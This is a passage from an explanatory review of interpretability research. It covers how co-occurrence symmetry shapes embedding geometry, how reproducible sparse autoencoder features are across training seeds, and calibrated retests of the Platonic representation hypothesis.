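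Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance, and zero if they occur independently. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this table. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude, gives every word one coordinate.

In the table of months built from Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes the table circulant, which means that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front.

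The four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose neighbouring seasons have a value of 0.4 and opposite seasons a value of 0:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The table has four eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8
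- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2

The first eigenvector is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The next two are a cosine and a sine, sampled every 90°. Used as coordinates, they place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months form the same saddle, which researchers call a Pringle after the crisp.

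Every circulant table has sines and cosines as eigenvectors, because shifting a wave around the cycle gives another wave of the same frequency. But symmetry does not determine which wave has the largest eigenvalue. If opposite seasons had the value 0.4 and neighbouring ones 0, the alternating eigenvector would have eigenvalue 1.4 and the circle 0.6. The embedding would then mainly separate winter and summer from spring and autumn. The circle has the larger eigenvalue only if neighbours occur together more often than opposites. For months, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the slowest waves then have the largest amplitudes.

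The derivation also needs an assumption about how training starts. Word2vec learns two vectors per word and uses only the dot products between the two sets, so it allows shears like the one in the opening section. Karkada and colleagues rule out these shears by assuming a particular kind of random starting point. Without that assumption, the circle could be an ellipse, although the months would still lie in a plane in the right order.

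### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, except for "May", which was out of place because it is also a verb. The researchers therefore left "May" out when choosing the axes. The language model Gemma 2 2B also misplaced "May" when given only the month's name. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded in later layers.

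Historical years do not repeat, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve rather than a circle. They did so in both the word embeddings and Gemma. In the embeddings, the curve had kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. These kinks are useful evidence because the geometry departs from the prediction where the text departs from the symmetry. For US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map in the word embeddings, Gemma and the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. In Gemma, however, Karkada and colleagues had to skip the first component, which reflected the number of tokens in each state's name.

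Karkada and colleagues compare the predicted and observed shapes mainly by plotting them side by side. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, score the match for the months in a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. But they calculated the "actual" positions directly from the co-occurrence table, so the score measures how symmetric the text is, not whether a language model learns the same geometry.

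### Removing the co-occurrences between months

Karkada and colleagues describe one test as removing all the sentences in which two months occur together. They actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if the months were independent. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original entries.

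The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year t, which the text does not have to state. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently at any given time, averaging over the year gives every pair of seasonal words a co-occurrence that depends only on the interval between their peaks. All the seasonal words therefore belong to one large circulant table.

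The leading eigenvalues of this table grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 144 entries, however many words there are, so it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the zeros, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the leading eigenvectors, which restore the missing pattern.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the months' own entries still at zero, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it and left the months in the wrong order. The circle can therefore survive without direct evidence of which months are neighbours, but it needs seasonal information. These results all concern word embeddings, because Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on edited text.

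### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as all the shifts around the calendar. Storan and colleagues prove that if a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, its simplest building blocks. For shifts around a cycle, these coordinates are sines and cosines. For rotations of a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, which are waves on the sphere's surface. The three simplest harmonics are the x, y and z coordinates, so they place the words on a sphere.

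Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving every chord up by the same interval, or swapping major and minor by inversion, leaves the co-occurrences roughly unchanged. A table with exactly this symmetry explains 82% of the variation in the real co-occurrence table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The leading circle is the circle of fifths, where neighbouring chords of the same type are seven semitones apart instead of one. As with the seasons, the symmetry allows several circles, and the co-occurrences determine which one is largest.

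The astronomical example began with *Sky sphere representation in language models*, in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position in the sky from the model's leading principal components, using a linear map fitted to the other objects. In six of the models, the lowest median error was between 12° and 21°. Three of the four mixture-of-experts models had the sphere, so it is not specific to dense networks. But it was much weaker with general prompts such as "the temperature of X is".

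Storan and colleagues reanalysed these activations and found spherical harmonics in the predicted order in five of the seven models. They also looked for the sphere in text. Embeddings from four stargazing guides matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2's activations.

The evidence from the guides is weaker than this comparison suggests. Storan and colleagues chose them from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences correlated with positions in the sky, which favours a match with the sphere. About one book in 24 would pass that test by chance. The general Wikipedia sample is 130 times larger than the guides, but it had no detectable correlation with positions in the sky. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model's training data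 could plausibly contain that much, but Storan and colleagues did not measure co-occurrences in any model's training data.

### Is it the text or the network?

The derivation implies that any method that compresses co-occurrences in roughly this way should learn a circle if the text has the right symmetry. Comparing ordinary language models cannot show whether the circle comes from the data or from a bias in the networks toward that shape, because the models all train on text with similar seasonal patterns.

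Two kinds of experiment could distinguish between these explanations. First, researchers could train the same architecture on text with a different symmetry. For example, they could change the co-occurrences of the months and the seasonal words so that December and January were no more closely related than other months far apart in the calendar year. If the data fix the shape, the circle should open into a curve like that of the years. Swapping the names of the months would only relabel the same circle. Second, researchers could train different architectures on identical text. If the data alone fix the shape, they should all learn the same one.

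None of the studies here runs the first experiment on the months in a language model. Prieto and colleagues did something similar in toy networks. When the hidden layer was narrow, the geometry changed with the correlations, from a ring to a figure of eight and a sphere. Models that learn a circle for the months also learn an open curve for the years, which also counts against a general preference for circles.

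The closest experiment in language models concerns numbers, whose embeddings contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on ordinary text and altered versions of it. In one version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies of numbers. The waves remained because those frequencies are periodic, but a linear classifier could no longer identify a number's last digit or whether it was odd or even. For models trained on the original text, the classifier scored 85 and 96 on these tasks, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100.

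Fu and colleagues compared architectures on identical text. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 78 and 95, close to the transformer. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had the same waves but stayed at chance unless they added residual connections. For numbers, the separable geometry therefore depends on both the co-occurrences and the architecture. But these experiments destroy structure in the text and do not replace one symmetry with another.

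Other researchers have changed the symmetry in the prompt instead of the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of neighbouring pairs from a ring in which the weekdays were scrambled. The calendar circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) stated the new order as a rule in the prompt. Just before Gemma-31B answered, the similarities between weekdays correlated at 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the calendar. A rule that arranged the days in a tree produced a tree-like geometry instead. Smaller models often kept the calendar order, and even in Gemma-31B it was still present at the weekday's own token. The architecture therefore does not force the weekdays into their usual circle, but these networks had already learned the calendar from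 their training text before they were prompted.

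## Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network

Several of the shapes in the previous sections come from SAE dictionaries, including the lobes in Gemma-2-2b and the circle of months, which Engels and colleagues found through groups of dictionary entries. These shapes describe the network only if a second SAE, trained on the same activations with only the seed changed, would find them too. Researchers can test this by comparing the two dictionaries' directions directly, since both describe the same activation space.

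### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's entries come in an arbitrary order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their entries first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs entries one-to-one to maximize their total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which determine when an entry becomes active. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

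Their first two SAEs had 32,768 entries each and were trained on the activations of one feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Both figures are far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it.

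Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some entries would remain unmatched no matter how many SAEs one trained.

Some unmatched entries are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the entry was active. The entry it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to it and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the network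 uses.

Paulo and Belrose also warn that a shared seed may explain some of the matches other researchers found between features in SAEs for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The team that released those SAEs told them that all of the SAEs had started from the same seed.

### How often a feature reappears

Comparing two SAEs cannot distinguish a feature that appears in almost every run from one that appears in half of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an entry with a similar decoder vector, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The entry's reappearance probability is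 this count divided by 95. Several entries could match the same counterpart, but requiring one-to-one matches changed the results very little.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the entries were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell between these thresholds. In another of their comparisons with the same layer and dictionary size, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

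The mean of 0.75 is also the share of entries that would match between two typical SAEs, so it can be compared with the 42% for Pythia-160M. The networks, layers and dictionary sizes differed, and so did the test, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. This requirement can greatly reduce the number of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both tests to the same dictionaries. About 48% of the entries had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with an entry in another run, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter test.

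The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2. TopK, which they used for the main experiment, keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

| SAE type | Active entries | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
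|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active entries improved the reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable. The older ReLU type rebuilt the activations least accurately but had hardly any unstable entries, which explains why earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. The trade-off is not strict, since the JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active entries and had a third as many unstable entries.

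Changing the training objective can also raise the shared fraction without producing many more shared features. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the strictly shared fraction of live entries rose from under 2% to about 35%. But one of these SAEs had only 1,699 live entries out of 16,384. If 35% of those were shared, it had about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would get much of the same benefit, but they did not train one.

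Stability also varies between layers and models. In GPT-2, the unstable share of a 16,384-entry dictionary fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2b, it was only 1.3% at layer 12, where Li and colleagues found their lobes, and 56% of the entries were stable. This makes it less likely that the lobes are an artifact of one training run, although the two groups used different SAEs. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries, but when Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size for Pythia-160M, the stable share at layer 4 rose from 42% to 63%, while the unstable share at layer 7 rose from 6% to 47%.

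Undertraining seems to explain only some of the unstable entries. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

### What the unstable features do

Most unstable features responded to spelling. A language model generated descriptions of the features from examples, and typical descriptions of unstable ones were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The difference was regular enough for GPT-5 to correctly classify 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable, given only the descriptions and some labelled examples.

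Unstable features also matter less to the network's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for the difference by removing four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

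Unstable features still have some use, however. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across their SAEs and trained them briefly. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable features. But during training, some features moved to less reproducible directions, presumably because this reduced the reconstruction error.

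Gerasimov and colleagues also used the same kind of control as Borobia and colleagues, training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, and unstable entries outnumbered stable ones over a wide range of matching thresholds. Fitting SAEs to transformer activations therefore does not by itself produce a large stable set. Automatic descriptions would not have revealed the difference, since many features of the random network also received high-scoring descriptions.

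### The same plane with different directions

An unstable feature may fail to reappear because the next SAE divides up the same part of activation space differently. For example, the three directions from the opening section lie at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane. If the activations fill the plane evenly, a second SAE could learn the same arrangement rotated by 60°, with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°.

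Each dictionary can rebuild any point in the plane from at most two active entries with non-negative strengths, so the two have the same reconstruction error and sparsity. They also have the same mutual angles, and therefore the same Gram matrix. But each direction in one dictionary is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, so its highest cosine similarity with any of them is 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries share no features.

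Because of the threshold, either all three features match or none do. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so all three would still match after any smaller rotation. After a random rotation, all three would match about 76% of the time. In larger subspaces, most random rotations would leave few matches, because two directions can differ in many more ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the entries for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Even so, the subspaces these entries spanned were more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

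In GPT-2, the evidence for shared subspaces is less clear. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. In samples of equal size, stable features filled about 620 of the 768 dimensions and unstable ones about 450 to 500. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. But some agreement is unavoidable, because any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions.

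A second test is harder to explain that way. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable entries from their decoder vectors alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable entries it found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were correct, was around 0.7, and almost the same on the dictionary of another seed. Labelling every entry as unstable would have scored about 0.2. The unstable features therefore occupy a recognisable region of activation space that recurs from run to run (a shared subspace, in the opening section's terms), although their individual directions do not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this accounts for every unstable feature.

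### Curved sets of features

The example assumed that activations fill a plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make a similar argument about concepts such as temperatures, colours and, as the previous section described, months, whose values lie along a curve or a curved surface, called a manifold. An SAE can capture the manifold, using a small fixed group of entries that together span the subspace containing it, or tile the manifold, with each entry active only on one stretch.

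Both methods leave the SAE some freedom, because many groups of directions span the same subspace and the boundaries between tiles can go in many places. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore learn different but equally valid dictionaries, and that this instability reflects the shape of the concept more than a failure of training.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tried to reconstruct several manifolds from a limited number of entries. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond two or three entries, which would have been enough for a curve in two or three dimensions if the SAEs had captured the manifolds. The SAEs instead used many partly redundant entries, each active on part of the manifold, which the researchers call dilution. On the manifold representing years, some entries responded to the last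 digit and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade.

Dilution makes the geometry of a dictionary hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant entries for each of colours, weekdays and temperatures, and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine entries into the right groups. Cosines between decoder vectors did not, but measures of which entries were active together worked much better. The test was small, but the result is a reason not to look for manifolds only among entries that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did.

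The connection to seeds has been argued but not yet measured, because the SAEs for Llama differed in type, size and sparsity but not in seed. It is also unclear how many unstable features belong to manifolds. Those in GPT-2 mostly responded to fragments such as "Tor" and "-el", which do not form an obvious curve. These features could still share a subspace for spelling, just as the artificial features shared a plane.

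### When only one dictionary fits

The opposing view is that a correct dictionary exists and that larger, better-trained SAEs recover more and more of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions, with positive strengths, from a fixed list of M. They call these directions atoms. Two further assumptions do most of the work:

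- No combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. Any rival dictionary has to meet the corresponding condition for its own entries.
- Every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all.

Under these assumptions, if another dictionary with M entries rebuilds every activation exactly, using at most K entries at once, it must consist of the same atoms in a different order. No exact dictionary can work with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer than M entries can be exact only if it sometimes uses at least 2K of them at once.

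This is easy to see when K is 1, because each activation then lies along a single atom. A dictionary with fewer directions than atoms must miss at least one atom, and rebuilding that atom takes at least two entries. Peng and colleagues prove that the number of active entries also has to double for larger K.

The theorem and the rotated triangle are consistent. If only one of the three features is active at a time, the activations lie on three rays. The rotated dictionary then needs two entries for each ray, while the original needs one, so a sufficiently strict sparsity rule favours the original. If two features can be active at once, the activations fill the plane and either dictionary works. The theorem does not cover that case, because the three directions cancel when they are equally strong, which violates its first assumption. The same is true of the 20 features in a plane in the artificial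 data of Gerasimov and colleagues. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often networks use a few dimensions to represent several features that can be active together.

The second assumption is also demanding. If 64 features out of many thousands are active at a time, almost none of the possible sets of 64 will ever occur in text. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem that does not need every combination. It covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate, as long as any two atoms sometimes occur apart and the strengths of the active atoms vary enough. A dictionary of m entries then recovers any atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. If the frequency of atoms falls as one over the square of their rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms that grows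 only as the square root of m, though SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations.

The theory predicts that common features should reappear in other SAEs and that their number should grow with the dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For Google's gemini-embedding-2, they retrained SAEs of three sizes with new seeds. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, matches covered 91.8% of a dictionary with 512 entries, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The percentage falls as the dictionary grows, as in the work of Paulo and Belrose, but the number of matched features rises from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856.

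Features also persisted when Peng and colleagues changed the dictionary size or the training text. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The principal components of the same collections mostly shared no directions, and never more than 15%, so overlap between the collections is unlikely to explain all of the agreement between the SAEs.

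Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones. This fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it, because an SAE sees more examples of a common feature and incurs a larger loss by misplacing its direction, so the same pattern would be expected without a unique dictionary. A better test is whether the unmatched features become stable as SAEs improve. They should eventually settle on unique atoms if those exist, but some should remain unstable indefinitely if the features share a subspace that SAEs can divide up in several equally good ways. The plateau at 8% in GPT-2 favours the shared-subspace explanation, but it comes from a single dictionary size and sparsity level, and Peng and colleagues would expect the wrong sparsity level to prevent recovery. The mixed effect of dictionary size on stability is also inconclusive.

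Peng and colleagues also reply to the argument from manifolds. They took 12 entries related to months from their largest Gemini SAE and recorded how active each was on the 366 dates of a leap year. A plot of these activations, without the decoder vectors, still had a curved structure. Eight colour entries gave a similar result. A manifold can therefore arise from ordinary features that are active together in a regular pattern. However, Peng and colleagues selected the entries by inspection and did not test whether an SAE trained with a new seed would contain the same 12.

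### Removing a feature and its match

Matching directions is only a proxy for what most researchers want to know, which is whether two features do the same thing in the network. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the feature's match in an SAE with another seed. A pair passed if

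‖second change − first change‖² ≤ ¼ ‖first change‖²

summed over 500 images that neither SAE had seen in training. The difference between the two changes could therefore be at most half the size of the first change.

Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The share that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Several controls rule out chance. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. When Li trained the second SAE on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. The low figure at layer 6 may be related to sparsity, because those SAEs had about 550 active entries at a time and the half-size ones had 76.

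Similar directions were necessary in these settings but not sufficient. Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with such cosines failed. To see why, it helps to compare what the two features add to the layer itself. Let c be the cosine between their decoder vectors, ρ the cosine between their lists of activation strengths across all image patches, and r the ratio of the sizes of those lists. The relative squared difference between their contributions is then

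1 + r² − 2rcρ.

This number is small only if the features point the same way, are active in the same places and are about equally strong. If c is 0.7, the number cannot fall below 0.51, even when the features are active on exactly the same patches. It can fall to 0.25 only if the product cρ is at least 0.87. Li's fitted rule for predicting which pairs would pass accordingly required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. The usual threshold of 0.7 works well for identifying features that are related beyond chance, but it is too loose to show that they are interchangeable.

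A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also too loose to show that the angles between features are the same. Suppose two features in one dictionary point in the same direction, and each has a match at a cosine of 0.7 in the other dictionary. If the matches deviate in opposite directions, they are 91° apart, and their overlap is about 0 instead of 1. Two dictionaries can therefore share most of their features by the usual test and still have different Gram matrices. A study that compares angles across seeds needs much closer matches or has to compare the angles directly.

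Li also checked whether several features of the second SAE could together replace a feature without a good match. A weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions, fitted to imitate the unmatched feature, passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in each setting. This result is compatible with shared subspaces. In the rotated triangle, the point at 60° activates only one entry of the second dictionary, and that entry points along 60°. The original feature at 0° also contributes to this point, but along 0°, so no weighting of the second dictionary's entries can imitate it. Removing all three entries has the same effect in either dictionary, while removing a single one does not.

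Some summary measures may be reproducible even when individual features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were within the dictionary was stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

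## Do whole representations converge? The Platonic hypothesis retested

Different networks have different activation spaces, so researchers cannot compare their directions one by one, as they can with two dictionaries for the same network. They can still compare how whole networks arrange their inputs, and the broadest claim of universality is about this arrangement. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and captions are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

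Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of tasks arranged photographs more alike than the weaker models did. They then gave language models the captions of Wikipedia images and gave vision models the images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. They suggest this happens because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. They also accept that convergence is limited when different kinds of input carry different information, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

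### Arranging inputs and arranging features

The hypothesis concerns similarities between inputs, while most of the earlier sections concerned angles between feature directions. The two are related. If input x contains feature i at strength fᵢ(x), the dot product of the activations for inputs x and y is

Σ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) (wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all pairs of features i and j.

Two networks with the same feature strengths and the same Gram matrix of feature directions therefore have identical similarities between inputs. The converse also holds if the inputs are varied enough. When all the dot products between inputs agree exactly, a rotation turns one network's activations into the other's, so every direction in one network has a counterpart in the other, and the angles between directions are the same in both networks.

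Partial agreement implies much less. Suppose each text has 32 active features of equal strength and an activation vector of length about 1. Each feature that two texts share adds 1/32, or about 0.03, to their dot product. If the feature directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, the overlaps between different features typically change the total by only about 0.02. Two networks with the same features but unrelated overlaps would therefore still largely agree on which texts are similar. Such agreement can be evidence that the networks share features without being evidence that those features are related to each other in the same way.

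### Two similarity scores

Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the k nearest other inputs in each network, usually with k = 10, and calculated the share of neighbours the two networks had in common. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. When they compared a vision model with a language model, each input was an image and its caption.

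The main alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. It starts by subtracting each network's average activation. If K and L are the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), with each sum over all entries.

CKA is the cosine between the two similarity tables, each written out as one long list, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's activations doesn't change it. CKA depends on the sizes of all the similarities, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest.

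### How unrelated networks can score 0.5

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger networks can score higher without being more alike. The first is width. For example, two unrelated representations might have 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, with every coordinate an independent random number with variance 1. They would be isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions.

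Each diagonal entry of K is a squared length, about 1,024. The other entries are dot products of unrelated vectors, typically about √1,024, or 32, in size. There are about 1,024 times as many of these, but their squares are about 1,024 times smaller, so the diagonal makes up about half the sum of squares. The diagonals of K and L match because squared lengths are always positive, and the remaining entries are unrelated, so the CKA is about 0.5.

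The same argument gives d/(d + n) for d dimensions and n inputs. Representations with 8,192 dimensions would score 0.89 on 1,024 inputs. The chance level for the overlap of k neighbours is k/(n − 1) for any number of dimensions, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Width also inflates the scores of networks whose representations are related. Two isotropic representations with a true CKA of 0.2 will score about 0.6 if each has 1,024 dimensions and they are compared on 1,024 inputs.

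The other problem is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it doesn't disappear. When Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated artificial networks with 2 to 128 layers, the best CKA score rose with the number of layers.

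### Calibration by shuffling

Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recalculate the score. This keeps each network's internal geometry and removes any relationship between the two. After repeating this many times (200 in their simulations), they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

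(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. In the example above, the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.5, so the calibrated score is about 0.2, the true value.

If the reported score is the highest across all layer pairs, the calibration has to account for that selection. In each round, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, recalculate the scores for all pairs and record the highest. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

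They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, as Huh and colleagues had. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Much of the trend also disappeared for other scores that depend on the whole geometry, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

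Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. Networks may still have global structure in common despite the loss of the trend, because calibrated CKA can be above zero without increasing with capability.

### How local is a neighbourhood?

A collection of 1,024 images is sparse, so some of an image's ten nearest neighbours may have little to do with it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that matched fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million, which was still far above chance.

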